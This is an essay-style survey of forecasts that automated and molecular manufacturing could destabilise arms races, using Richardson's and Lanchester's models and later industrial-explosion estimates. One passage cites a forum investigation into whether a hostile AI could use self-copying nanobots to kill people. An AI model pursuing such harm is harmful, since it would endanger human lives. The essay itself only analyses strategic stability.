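# Automated Production, Information Technology and the Stability of Military and Economic Relations

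## What automated production is and what strategists mean by stability

Automated production is design and manufacture in which machines do the physical and mental work, in the extreme case without any people. Its effect on relations between armed states first drew attention in discussions of molecular manufacturing, a proposed way of building products, including more manufacturing machines, by placing molecules with atomic precision. Writers on the subject call the hypothetical self-copying machine that would do this an assembler. In the 1980s and 1990s, several of them predicted that assemblers would set off uncontrollable arms races and break up world trade. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Mark Gubrud (1997) argued that even if assemblers proved unworkable, "information technology alone may lead to essentially the same dilemmas".

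We can test that claim at least partly, because a good deal of automation has arrived since 1997, though assemblers have not. The test requires some terms, mostly from Cold War strategy, and a little arithmetic.

### Design, manufacture and reproduction

Discussions of automation often run together three abilities that can exist apart.

In automated design, software does the mental work of turning a requirement, such as a drone that carries two kilograms for twenty kilometres, into drawings, parts lists and control code. People in a factory may still build the product. In automated manufacture, machines do the physical work. A plant that can run all night without workers may make only gearboxes, from a drawing an engineer finished years ago, and rely on another plant, with workers, to replace its worn bearings. A production system that can reproduce itself has to make every kind of part it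 contains, assemble the parts, and obtain the energy and raw material to do so.

Gubrud writes that a fully automated production system is "by definition potentially self-replicating". This is true if "system" means the whole production chain, from the mine and the power station to the machine-tool shop, because a chain that needs no people at any link can build another chain. A single factory with no workers doesn't qualify, because it still depends on its suppliers. A photograph of robots on an assembly line is therefore poor evidence of self-replication. A better test is how much work people still do elsewhere in the chain.

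Industrial economies already reproduce themselves without automation, since steelworks and machine shops make the parts for more steelworks and machine shops. But they need human labour, and the supply of trained people grows slowly. Gubrud thought that people, rather than materials or technology, set the scale of industry and had limited the pace of weapons development in the Cold War. If a machine could do an engineer's work, people could copy it without putting each copy through twenty years of schooling. If the supply of labour is what limits growth, removing the need for it would let output grow faster, at least until something else ran short. The accelerating growth of physical output once automated factories build more and better automated factories is called an industrial explosion.

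### Doubling time and the value of a lead

The doubling time, T, is the time a productive system needs to build a second system of equal capacity. (Estimates for real factories vary a great deal.) If all output goes into further growth and nothing runs short, a system that starts with capacity N0 has, after time t, a capacity of

N0 × 2^(t/T)

With a doubling time of one year, that is 32 times the original after five years.

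Now take two rivals with the same starting capacity and the same doubling time, and let one of them begin a period L earlier. When the follower has been growing for a time t, the leader has been growing for t + L. Divide one capacity by the other, and t cancels:

2^((t+L)/T) ÷ 2^(t/T) = 2^(L/T)

The leader's advantage, as a ratio, therefore stays fixed as long as both sides keep doubling, and its size depends on how many doublings fit into the lead. A six-month head start gives the leader about 7 percent more capacity if capacity doubles every five years, about 41 percent more if it doubles every year, and 64 times as much if it doubles every month. Gubrud wrote that each lost generation of replicators means roughly a two-to-one disadvantage in forces. If assemblers could copy themselves in fifteen minutes, as Gubrud supposed they might, an hour's delay would mean a disadvantage of sixteen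 to one.

The formula leaves out a few complications. Rivals seldom have equal technology, and a small difference in doubling time compounds even without a head start. If two countries start at the same size, one that doubles every ten months will be twice as large after five years as one that doubles every twelve. Growth also stops when ore, energy or suitable land runs out, and the follower then catches up unless the leader has already made use of its lead. A country's capacity to make weapons may also go unused. American car makers had been able to build tanks for years before the government had them do it in 1942. Strategists use the term latent capacity for this unused ability to make weapons quickly.

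If the doubling time is short enough, even a brief lead might in principle grow into a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology or power large enough to dominate the world completely. Gubrud doubted that any country would gain one, but thought the fear of a rival gaining one would be enough to start a race.

### Stability, the security dilemma and striking first

Cold War strategists judged stability by how much a government would gain by going first, not by how calm relations were.

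An arms race is stable when surging ahead in building weapons brings no significant advantage. This holds when the other side will match any increase, and when the balance of power does not depend sensitively on who is a little ahead. The later Cold War came fairly close to this condition. Gubrud estimates that the United States and the Soviet Union could each have built several times as many nuclear weapons without ruining themselves, but they had no reason to. Around 1950, by contrast, American advocates of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb believed that being first mattered greatly. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, recounts their view that if the Soviets got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain", while opponents of the programme thought the American margin of safety wide enough to survive coming second.

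Crisis stability is the condition in which moving or striking first in a crisis brings no significant advantage. Around 1960, new long-range missiles could reach an air base with only minutes of warning, so commanders had to consider that bombers still on the ground might be destroyed there. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 happened during this period. Missile submarines eased the problem because no one could find and destroy them all in an opening attack, and a force that will survive doesn't have to be used right away. The doubling arithmetic applies directly to arms races, but it can't determine whether a crisis will be stable, because that depends on what kind of weapons the factories make and where governments put them.

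Behind both ideas stands the security dilemma, which Jervis defines as the situation in which many of the means a state uses to increase its own security decrease the security of others. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open. The same navy could cut off Germany's trade and take its colonies. When Germany built a large fleet in turn, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Each government could see its own ships as protection and the other's as a threat. (Jervis adds that the British were half right, since the German fleet really was an anti-British instrument.)

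Jervis asks two questions to judge how bad the dilemma is at a given time. Does it cost more or less than a dollar of defence to offset a dollar of attacking forces? And with existing forces, is it better to attack or to wait? The cost question matters most for arms races. If defence is cheaper, each side can answer a build-up with a smaller one, and the race dies down. Fast, cheap production therefore does not by itself make rivals less secure, because it might lower the cost of interceptors and fortifications more than the cost of attacking forces. Gubrud's claim also needs the premise that the new weapons reward whoever has more of them or uses them first.

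Writers on first strikes also distinguish preemptive from preventive attacks. A government attacks preemptively when it believes the enemy is about to strike. The usual example is Israel's attack on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, though historians dispute whether an Egyptian attack was imminent. A government attacks preventively when it expects a rival to be much stronger later, as when Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, with no Iraqi attack in prospect. In his 1997 paper, Gubrud uses "preemptive" for a superpower's attack on a competitor because it is building up quickly, which is preventive by these definitions. Short warning times tempt governments to preempt, but a short doubling time in automated production gives them a reason to attack preventively, even when there is no crisis.

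### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, wrote down the best-known model of an arms race. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives it in this form:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the arms of two countries, and the left-hand sides are the rates at which those arms grow. The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, and a and b how strongly each country's own arms hold back further arming. The constants g and h stand for grievances and are negative when a country is content.

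Arms levels settle at a fixed point if ab > kl and run away if ab < kl. If country Y adds one unit of arms, country X, given time to adjust fully, adds k/a units in reply, and Y then responds with (k/a) × (l/b) units. When this product is less than one, which is the same condition as ab > kl, each round is smaller than the last, as in Jervis's argument about cheap defence.

If k = l = 0.2, g = h = 1, and both countries start with no arms, the race settles when a = b = 0.3, because ab (0.09) is greater than kl (0.04). Lowering a and b to 0.1 reduces ab to 0.01, which is less than kl, and both arsenals grow without limit.

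| Time | Arms of each side, a = b = 0.3 | Arms of each side, a = b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.3 | 17 |
| 20 | 8.6 | 64 |
| 30 | 9.5 | 191 |
| 40 | 9.8 | 536 |

The two columns differ only in a and b, while fear and grievance stay the same. Richardson (1951), in *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*, described a and b as measures of "the objection to the cost of rearmament". Weapons take money and workers that voters and ministers would like to use elsewhere, and the objection grows as a country acquires more weapons.

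Production that needs little labour could weaken that complaint. If it does, a and b fall, and a rivalry that used to settle may stop settling. This is an inference from the model, since Richardson was not writing about automated factories, but Jervis and Gubrud lend it some support. Jervis observes that the security dilemma operates less strongly when pressing domestic concerns raise the opportunity cost of arms, and the converse would be that it operates more strongly when arms cost little. Gubrud remarks that people tire, make mistakes and resist the burden of futile arms races, and that a fully automated war machine would meet no such resistance. Cheaper arms would also mean larger arsenals well before a and b fell far enough to cause a runaway race. With the other numbers as above, each side settles at 10 when a = b = 0.3, but at 20 when they are 0.25 and at 100 when they are 0.21.

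Automation may also make an arms race more stable. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, add a delay between one side's arming and the other's response, to cover intelligence work, parliamentary debate and the building of factories. They prove that even a race with ab > kl loses its stability if the delay is too long. For the settling case in the table, their formula puts the limit at about 3.1 units of time. Faster factories would shorten the delay, which helps stability in this model. Without real numbers, the model cannot show whether this gain would outweigh the loss from a smaller a and b.

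### How far to trust the model

The model is hard to test against real data. Richardson's own test, reproduced in the lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, used the combined defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. Richardson treated the two alliances as identical and plotted the yearly increase against the total. The four points lay almost on a straight line, giving a k − a of about 0.73 a year. A positive value means a runaway arms race, and war did follow. But four points are very few, and, as Smith points out, budgets can also grow exponentially for purely domestic reasons or because both sides are responding to a third country.

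Smith reports that most surveys have since found only limited support for stable equations of this kind. India and Pakistan appeared to fit them from 1962 to 1997, but the relation seems to have broken down at about the time both went nuclear. One problem is that Richardson never specified what the symbols stand for. The letters a and b could also represent the speed at which a country moves towards a force level it has already chosen, or bureaucratic inertia, and in either case cheaper production need not lower them. The inference about automation therefore depends on reading a and b as costs.

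Whether arms levels settle also depends on what governments react to. If each government responds to the gap between the two arsenals rather than to the size of the other's, arms levels always settle as long as a and b are above zero, however small. Richardson rejected this version as inadequate because arms races do occur, but he allowed that this sort of rivalry had some effect.

Even a runaway solution does not predict war, because the equations include no decision to fight, and exponential growth could in principle end in bankruptcy. "Stable" here means only that arms levels settle, whereas strategists ask who gains by surging ahead or striking first. Two heavily armed countries could keep their arms at a steady level and still have strong reason to shoot first in a crisis. Richardson called the treatment "a caricature", and it is best used to see the direction of a change's effect.

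Brito and Intriligator (1999), in *Increasing returns to scale and the arms race*, raise an objection that applies particularly to automated production. They argue that Richardson's model assumes constant or diminishing returns in making weapons, while electronics and software give increasing returns because the first copy is expensive and later ones are cheap. An arms race may then have several stable levels, some better for both sides than others, and an arms control agreement could move the rivals from a high level to a low one. They want to replace Richardson's model altogether. If they are right, the condition ab > kl becomes less useful for predicting where a race will end as software makes up more of a weapon's cost.

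## The forecast of an arms race with molecular manufacturing

The military forecast dates from 1986, when the American engineer Eric Drexler devoted a chapter of *Engines of Creation* to what governments might do with assemblers. His argument starts from a guess about how fast an assembler could copy itself. If it contains about a billion atoms and can place a million a second, it takes a thousand seconds, or about seventeen minutes, to build a copy. That is roughly as fast as bacteria divide in good conditions. If nothing runs short, one assembler becomes more than 68 billion in ten hours.

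Drexler also thought that engineers could design weapons for assemblers years before anyone had an assembler, because atoms are standard parts whose behaviour chemists already understand well. He called this design-ahead. The first state with a working assembler could begin by copying existing weapons in stronger and lighter materials, then build the new weapons it had already designed. Drexler expected that such a state could create a decisive military force with unprecedented speed, if not quite overnight.

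Drexler added only a few sentences on advanced AI, which he said states could use "to similar ends". Automated engineering would speed up both design-ahead and the development of the assembler itself, and AI systems that could build better AI systems might improve explosively.

Design-ahead makes it hard for rivals to judge each other's strength, because satellites can't photograph stored designs as they can missile silos. Even the owner can't be sure the weapons will work, since they have never been fired. Gubrud, writing eleven years later, worried about such "virtual" arsenals and thought that secret, untested weapons would undermine a government's confidence that it could retaliate.

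### How the build-up would go

Drexler's chapter mentions programmable germs among the things a state might design in advance. Gubrud dismissed such exotic weapons. He argued that a germ that kills people with certain DNA would endanger its makers, would probably be easy to defend against, and would be useless against an enemy whose war machine doesn't depend on people. *Nanotechnology and International Security* instead attributes the danger to how many weapons each side has and how quickly it can get more.

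Gubrud expected a research race to begin once an assembler seemed achievable within about five years. The research would cost billions of dollars, and the cost of finishing early would rise so steeply that even heavy spending might gain a country only a few years. Several powers would therefore probably have the technology at about the same time. They would then start to build up their forces, perhaps slowly and cautiously at first, and others would notice and respond. Because production would cost so little, only artificial restraint would hold a country back. Gubrud thought a large gap between what states could cheaply make and what they had made was very unlikely to last long.

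This step needs more support than Gubrud gives it. States can leave the capacity to build more weapons unused if using it would gain them nothing, as the Cold War nuclear powers did for decades with warheads. The forecast therefore depends on how much an extra thousand or million weapons would be worth, and Gubrud thought weapons made by assemblers differed from warheads in this respect.

Assemblers would first copy themselves, with each generation taking perhaps fifteen minutes. The resulting mass of assemblers would then make more specialised production machinery, which would make the weapons. Gubrud estimated that the whole sequence could take as little as a day. Early systems would be slower and would need vats of fluid, special feedstocks and more energy.

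The doubling would stop when matter and energy ran short, possibly within hours. Energy might run short first. Separating a kilogram of carbon from carbon dioxide takes at least 33 megajoules, so all the electricity the world now generates would yield roughly 100 tonnes of carbon a second, or about nine million tonnes a day. At that limit, the mass of weapons would grow steadily instead of doubling. Once both sides had reached such a limit, the one that started an hour late would be only an hour's production behind, so a government that wanted to exploit its lead would have to act almost at once.

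Gubrud expected the rivalry to continue, with each side rearranging and improving its forces and trying to take more material from the oceans and space unless the powers had already divided them up. A weaker country might start building early and in secret, then feel compelled to use its advantage before losing it.

### What a two-to-one advantage is worth

A state that started building one or two generations late would face what Gubrud calls a "few-to-one imbalance". Gubrud thought this might be enough to assure the success of a first strike, but did not calculate it. A common tool for the purpose is the square law that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester devised during the First World War, with air combat in mind. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, derives it from two equations:

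dR/dt = −gG

dG/dt = −rR

R and G are the numbers of red and green units still fighting, and r and g are the numbers of enemy units that each red or green unit destroys per unit of time. Each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting at it. If we divide one equation by the other and integrate, we find that the quantity

rR² − gG²

stays the same throughout the battle. If it is positive at the start, green is the side that runs out. Effectiveness enters once, but numbers enter squared.

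Suppose the units are equally good and red starts with twice as many as green. If green's starting force counts as 1, the constant is 4 − 1 = 3. When green has no units left, R² equals 3, so red still has 1.73 of its original 2, or 87 percent. Red has twice the guns, and each of its units receives only half as much fire.

The law changes if both sides fire blindly into an area, as artillery often does. A shot is then more likely to hit when there are more targets, which penalises the larger force. Fighting strength becomes proportional to numbers instead of their square, and red wins with only half its force left. The table applies both versions of the law to a follower that starts late with equally good weapons.

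| Generations the follower has lost | Leader's advantage in numbers | Leader's survivors, aimed fire | Leader's survivors, unaimed fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 1.4 to 1 | 71% | 29% |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 87% | 50% |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 97% | 75% |
| 4 | 16 to 1 | 99.8% | 94% |

With aimed fire, Gubrud was if anything too cautious. A lead of half a generation, or seven to eight minutes at the estimated fifteen minutes per generation, gives the leader twice the fighting strength. A follower one generation behind would need weapons four times as effective to fight to a draw, and a follower two generations behind would need them to be sixteen times as effective.

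These results require that all the units on both sides can reach each other from the start. MacKay gives an example in which red has twice as many units but each green unit is three times as effective. Red wins a single mass battle, but if green can split red into halves and fight them one after the other, green wins with nearly 60 percent of its force intact. When the units on both sides are equally effective, a force outnumbered two to one can cancel its disadvantage by fighting the larger force in four equal parts, one at a time.

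The law also assumes that losses accumulate gradually while both sides shoot. It applies poorly to a surprise attack that destroys most of a force before it can fire back, or to nuclear weapons, where one warhead can destroy many targets and a few surviving warheads can ruin a country.

Its record on real battles is mixed. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) reviews earlier work on Iwo Jima, where the square law accounts for more than 99 percent of the variation in the data. But the linear law accounts for 90 percent and a logarithmic law for 94 percent, so Iwo Jima is weak evidence for the square law in particular. The basic laws fail at Kursk, the 1943 tank battle, apparently because terrain and changing tactics altered each side's effectiveness from day to day. MacKay expects such failures because battles that match the model, with constant slaughter and no tactics, are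 unlikely to leave good daily records, while well-recorded battles tend to be strings of separate small engagements.

MacKay also reports Hartley's analysis of many battles, in which the best-fitting exponents make numbers matter less than effectiveness. With those exponents, the larger force in the two-to-one calculation still wins, but only about a quarter of it survives. A general who expected to keep 87 percent of an army might well attack when one who expected to keep a quarter would not. Gubrud's two-to-one ratio follows from the arithmetic of doubling, but the temptation to attack with that advantage depends heavily on the kind of fighting.

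### Forces mixed together at sea and in space

Gubrud's scenario for the oceans fits Lanchester's assumptions better than most real battles do. No one owns the high seas or near-Earth orbit, so both sides could fill them with small armed devices, and opposing forces would be in contact throughout the same volume. It would be hard to defeat such a force one part at a time.

It would be easier to ambush it. Gubrud supposed that the attacker could send an encrypted order shortly beforehand, so that all its devices fired at the same moment. The victim's devices might have instructions to counterattack automatically, but a warning can travel no faster than light, and relaying it takes further time. The nearest enemy is already close enough to shoot. As each side adds devices the gaps shrink, and with them the time a strike needs. (In a fixed volume the average gap falls with the cube root of the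 number of devices, so three doublings cut it in half.)

We can estimate the advantage of such an ambush with the square law. If two forces are equal and the attacker's first shots destroy half of the other side before it responds, the attacker wins the remaining two-to-one battle with 87 percent of its force left. This surprise gives the same advantage as a full generation's lead in production. But if each device can hit only one target before the reply, a side with half as many devices as its opponent can at best draw level by shooting first. The ambush is therefore most attractive when the two forces are about the same size, so equality, which stabilised the later Cold War, would be destabilising here.

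Gubrud also thought that once a build-up had filled the sea with tiny sensors, anything as large as a Trident missile submarine could hide only where its owner could keep the sensors out.

The pressure to strike first would be less extreme on land, because frontiers keep most forces apart and the time needed to strike does not fall towards zero as their numbers grow. Gubrud still expected that fast missiles along a border could do enormous damage in the first minutes of a war, which would give the country facing them a reason to fire first. Countries might even need to defend their bedrock, since an attacker could tunnel beneath a country and blow it up.

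The argument about the sea depends on both powers letting their forces mix. Two governments that understood the danger would have good reason to keep their devices apart, as armies do on land. Gubrud would presumably reply that neither government wants to leave the oceans to the other, and that skirmishes over territory and captured equipment would probably begin early. That is plausible for rivals who already distrust each other, but it is a political judgement that does not follow from the replication rate.

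### Whether nuclear weapons would still deter

A first strike at sea is pointless if it ends with the attacker's cities destroyed. Gubrud acknowledges that the case for instability holds "from a purely military perspective", setting aside the balance of terror, and then asks whether assemblers could remove that balance.

Molecular manufacturing might help a country defend itself against nuclear attack in several ways. Machines could dig deep shelters for a whole population, perhaps within days, and supply systems to evacuate the cities into them in a few hours. Assemblers could also produce interceptors in almost any number. A nuclear defence has to be nearly perfect, because even one missile that gets through does unacceptable damage, but a mass of interceptors might cope with a limited arsenal, especially if sabotage had already reduced it. Gubrud imagined insect-sized devices that would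 infiltrate missile bases in peacetime and disable the weapons on command. Governments have traditionally tolerated spying, but a country that found such devices on its bases would have to decide whether they were there to spy or it was already under attack.

Gubrud acknowledges that all of this works only against an opponent that does not respond. A threatened nuclear power could hide its weapons better, design new ways to deliver them, or build more. Gubrud estimated that with conventional technology, countries such as China and India could reach tens of thousands of warheads in about a decade, and the United States hundreds of thousands. With assemblers, arsenals might reach millions. Small molecular machines would probably be sensitive to radiation, so states might also build radiological weapons that would poison whole regions for both the machines and living things.

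Gubrud never quite settles which tendency would win. He writes that so many nuclear weapons "ought to serve as a sufficient deterrent" to any adventure likely to bring on their use, but he concludes that deterrence will become obsolete. Perhaps the best way to reconcile the two claims is that deterrence might hold for a while at a far more dangerous level, with commanders tempted to believe that they could confine a war to the sea or to space. On that reading, someone could accept the whole analysis of replication and still reasonably doubt the prediction of war.

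### Later versions and a more hopeful assessment

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a think tank that Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix founded in the early 2000s, took up the forecast and changed its emphasis. Its first list of dangers, summarised in KurzweilAI's *Dealing with future nanotech dangers* (2003), included a "disruptive and unstable arms race" between two competing nations. According to Newswise's *Massive Manufacturing*, the race would be less stable than the nuclear one because developing weapons would be "much cheaper, faster, and easier to hide".

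Hiding matters more here than it did for Gubrud. Treder (2005), in *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, points out that a nuclear programme needs large research and industrial efforts, which other countries can track. A molecular factory would let engineers build and test prototypes cheaply, and once they had settled on a design it could turn out huge numbers overnight. Governments would hardly be able to tell how much war-making capacity a neighbour might have in the near future. More countries would also have the technology than now have nuclear weapons, so regional conflicts could spread more easily, and rival groups within a country might arm themselves too. (Treder thought that the decline of trade would remove another restraint.)

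Treder concedes that uncertainty about an enemy could encourage caution, but thinks it could also increase the temptation to strike in order to stop the technology spreading. (Like Gubrud, Treder calls such preventive strikes preemptive.) *Small Machines, Big Choices*, by Treder and Phoenix, describes a fast-moving arms race that leads to global war. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014), Phoenix was still warning of exponential weapons production, decisive advantage and preemptive strikes more than a decade after the first list.

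Gubrud's timetable would be much slower with a figure from Treder, who describes portable factories that produce their own weight in goods every day. If the goods are more factories, the doubling time is about a day. A rival that starts an hour late is then only about 3 percent behind, and it would have to start a whole day late to fall behind by two to one. That is still very fast by the standards of diplomacy, but it gives a government time to notice a build-up and start its own.

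Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, doubt that an arms race would happen. They observe that only ten of roughly 200 countries have built nuclear weapons, and only two of those ran an open-ended race. They see no comparable races in chemical or biological weapons. States constantly improve their armaments, generally without causing war.

The nuclear comparison is less reassuring than it looks. Building a bomb is expensive, difficult and easy to detect, which is partly why most countries have never done it. Molecular manufacturing would matter to strategists because it would remove those obstacles. Their military discussion also doesn't address doubling times or mingled forces, the particular mechanisms Gubrud describes.

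Umbrello and Baum have a stronger argument about which weapons governments want. They argue that most states have been moving away from very destructive weapons and towards accurate ones, which achieve military goals with fewer deaths. Precision weapons are expensive, but if molecular manufacturing made them cheap, the United States and Russia might rely on them for deterrence and agree to give up nuclear weapons, which would remove the risk of a nuclear winter. Gubrud expected frightened governments to enlarge their nuclear arsenals instead. Who is right may depend on whether governments believe the cheap precision weapons can destroy nuclear forces. If they can, the side with the smaller or more exposed arsenal has little reason to disarm. Umbrello and Baum themselves note that governments would be more willing to use precision weapons than nuclear ones.

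"Automated Production, Information Technology and the Stability of Military and Economic Relations" places more concern on rogue states and terrorists, who could also acquire powerful and easily hidden arsenals. It weighs this danger against better sensors, vaccines and other defences, and against the small number of groups that actually want to cause global destruction. It does not quantify any of these factors, and concludes only tentatively that the net military effect would be beneficial.

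### Whether anyone can build it

All these predictions assume that molecular manufacturing is possible. The best-known critic of this assumption was Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who shared the Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecules called fullerenes. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that an assembler would have to hold many atoms at once in a very small space to control a chemical reaction, and that its fingers, being made of atoms, would be too fat to fit. He also argued that the fingers would be too sticky, because an atom that bonded to one might not come off.

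Drexler answered that an assembler doesn't need such fingers. The ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, joins molecules in a programmed order without gripping every atom. In an exchange that *Chemical & Engineering News* printed in December 2003, Smalley accepted that enzyme-like tools could do precise chemistry, but asked how they would work without water, and how machines that depended on water could make steel or silicon chips. Drexler replied that machines in a vacuum would press reactive molecules together in the right positions, and that his proposal had never involved such enzymes. Smalley did not believe that pushing molecules together would reliably produce the intended reaction.

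The ribosome answers the broadest form of the objection, since it shows that nature can build by following molecular instructions, but it is not evidence that hard, dry machinery can build almost anything, which the military forecast depends on. In *Soft Machines* (2004), the physicist Richard Jones argued that such designs work against conditions at the molecular scale, where heat keeps everything shaking and surfaces stick together. Cells use soft components that make use of the shaking.

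In a conversation that Open Philanthropy (2015) recorded, Drexler explained that *Engines of Creation* tried to estimate the limits of what was likely to be possible, using a less conservative standard of proof than the technical book *Nanosystems* (1992). The arms-race literature took the ideas of free-moving assemblers and fifteen-minute copying largely from *Engines of Creation*.

Later reviews did not settle the question. A committee of the US National Research Council judged in 2006 that no one could yet reliably predict the speed, error rates or efficiency of such systems, which determine the doubling time. Open Philanthropy's researchers found no consensus on the feasibility of molecular manufacturing and little academic attention to it. The United States began a multi-billion-dollar nanotechnology programme in 2001, but, as Umbrello and Baum recount, researchers in the field played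 down molecular manufacturing in favour of more modest goals. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a forum investigation into whether a hostile AI could use self-copying molecular machines to kill people, reviewed the research on building diamond-like structures atom by atom, which consists mostly of computer simulation.

As of December 2026, no one has built an assembler. Scanning tunnelling microscopes can move single atoms into chosen positions, but at one atom a second, a microscope would need about thirty-two years to place the billion atoms in Drexler's machine. Chemists have made more progress with molecules that move or fold in useful ways. They won Nobel Prizes for molecular machines in 2016 and for computational protein design in 2024. Drexler had proposed designed proteins as a first step in 1981. None of these molecules can build copies of itself or weapons such as missiles.

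Enthusiasts' predictions of when molecular manufacturing would arrive have been poor so far. In KurzweilAI's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003), Phoenix has "very little doubt" that the technology will arrive within three decades and thinks it might take only ten years. The ten years ended in 2013, and the three decades end in 2033. Gubrud was more careful, writing in 1997 that "no one is even close" and that a small team could not achieve it in the near term.

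### Information technology without assemblers

If assemblers never worked, Gubrud's argument would rest on advanced artificial intelligence. Gubrud used this term for systems, much stronger than the software of 1997, that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can learn and reason with general knowledge, and can do essentially any industrial or military job that needs a human mind. They would have to be able to run a mine or a factory, fly an aircraft, analyse intelligence and plan a battle, but they would not have to resemble people or be conscious.

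Gubrud believed that the need for people had held back military production in the Cold War. Computers had already taken over some mental work, and people had long predicted robot soldiers, but there had never been a general replacement for the human brain. Gubrud relied on the roboticist Hans Moravec's extrapolations of computer power, which suggested that computers would match brains at equal cost within a few decades.

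Such a machine could work on a weapon design without a break, with direct access to databases, fast calculation and automated test benches. Engineers could link many copies to work on a large problem, limited only by how many computers factories could make. Even a system that only equalled human intelligence would therefore probably outperform people. Eventually, Gubrud argued, a government would have a production and war machine that it could order into action "without delay or resistance". The machine's abilities would still have limits, but well beyond anything in historical experience.

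Gubrud also considered how the two technologies might interact. AI engineers could help design the first assemblers, and assemblers could build far more powerful computers, so the worst case would be for assemblers to arrive at the same time as the AI software or after it. If assemblers came early, people would at least have time to get used to the idea of self-copying factories. Umbrello and Baum report that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would prefer AI to come first, because well-designed AI might help humanity manage the dangers of molecular manufacturing. Gubrud's main concern was how suddenly states could arm, while Bostrom's was whether anyone would be in control.

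The claim that information technology would lead to "essentially the same dilemmas" is too broad. It could most easily produce a race to design better weapons, because copied engineers could speed up design without assemblers. A race to build more weapons would be harder to produce, since ordinary factories would still have to make them. Seas full of tiny combatants would be harder still, because they require machines that are both very small and very cheap.

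Gubrud concedes part of this. Automated manufacturing in bulk, with furnaces, presses and machine tools, would probably have a much slower replication cycle than molecular manufacturing, so a delay would matter much less. Gubrud gives no figure for the slower cycle, but if capacity doubled once a year, a month's delay would leave a rival only about 6 percent behind. It would take a four-year delay to put the rival as far behind as a one-hour delay would with assemblers that replicate every fifteen minutes.

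## Factories that build factories without nanotechnology

Several writers have estimated the replication time that Gubrud left open, and most conclude that ordinary industry could double its capacity in about a year if AI and robots did all the work. The figure is so common that each writer's source for it is worth checking.

### A factory on the Moon and a machine shop in a shed

In the summer of 1980, NASA brought a team to the University of Santa Clara to work out how a factory on the Moon might build copies of itself from lunar soil. A rocket would land a "seed" of 100 tons. Robots would dig up the soil, extract the useful elements, cast and machine parts, and assemble them into more robots, furnaces and solar panels. The seed would copy itself in a year, so ten years of copying would multiply it about a thousandfold.

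One of the team's main worries was closure, a system's ability to make every material and part it contains. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, report that complete closure requires processing far more material than partial closure. A lunar factory could supply more than 90 percent of its own materials by processing between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of product. If it used all 84 elements in the team's estimate for American industry, it would have to process nearly 3,000 kilograms to supply the rest. The team cut this to 45 kilograms by designing machines that needed only 18 elements. The factory could instead import the last 5 to 10 percent from Earth as "vitamins".

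The one-year figure is based on much less engineering. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), the team assumed a mass of 100 tons partly because NASA could plausibly land that much and earlier studies had used similar numbers, and it assumed one year for similar reasons. The figure therefore doesn't support later estimates of one year.

Freitas and Merkle also plotted replication time against mass for 126 living species and nine actual or proposed machines. The points lie roughly along the curve

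t = 1.78 × 10⁷ × M^(1/4)

where t is in seconds and M in kilograms. A replicator sixteen times as heavy takes about twice as long to copy itself. For a 100-ton factory the curve gives about ten years, ten times as long as the NASA team assumed. For Drexler's assembler, if its billion atoms are carbon, it gives about twenty minutes, close to Drexler's own estimate of seventeen. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all the points are living things and Drexler's estimate already matched the speed of bacteria.

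Machines don't have to follow the curve, because their copying time also depends on how many parts they have and how many of those are supplied ready-made. But small machines do have one advantage, because a cutting tool or robot arm moving at a given speed has less distance to cover.

The engineer Carl Feynman relied on this advantage in designing a machine shop that would fit in a metal shed a metre on each side and weigh about 50 kilograms. Feynman reckoned that a machinist needs about a year to build all the tools in an ordinary machine shop. Tools at one-fifth scale finish their work five times as fast, and robot arms that never rest put in four times a person's hours, but Feynman doubled the time to allow for their clumsiness. The result is

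1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 1/10 year

or about five weeks. The fourth-root curve would give a year and a half for something of this weight.

The shed makes much less of itself than the lunar factory would. Someone has to deliver steel castings, electronics and other parts, so the five weeks leave out the foundry and the chip plant. Everything other than steel and lubricant comes to only about 2 percent of the weight, but that 2 percent includes the parts that are hardest to make. A replicator can be as fast as its designer likes if its components arrive nearly finished. (The NASA team's example was a robot that reproduces by putting a fuse into another robot, complete except for the fuse.)

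Freitas and Merkle doubted that anyone would pay for a large self-copying factory. Twenty doublings would turn one factory into about a million, but at the speed of ordinary machinery this would take 2 to 20 years, and the investor would be left with nearly obsolete factories. This objection is weaker for a government that wants industrial capacity as a basis for military power, or for an owner who can sell part of the output along the way.

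### Two routes to one year

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Davidson and Hadshar, treats the whole economy as the thing that copies itself and predicts that this will happen in three stages.

At first AI would direct human workers, for instance by watching through their phones and advising them. Forethought guesses that better workers would double physical output, better-run firms would triple it, and office workers moving to manual jobs would double it again, about tenfold in all. Robots would then replace the workers, and networks of factories could build more such factories without people. Because smaller machines copy themselves faster, engineers would keep shrinking them until they reached the third stage, nanotechnology. On this account, an industrial explosion leads to molecular manufacturing, and states would already have lived through very rapid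 growth before facing the vast numbers of tiny weapons Gubrud describes.

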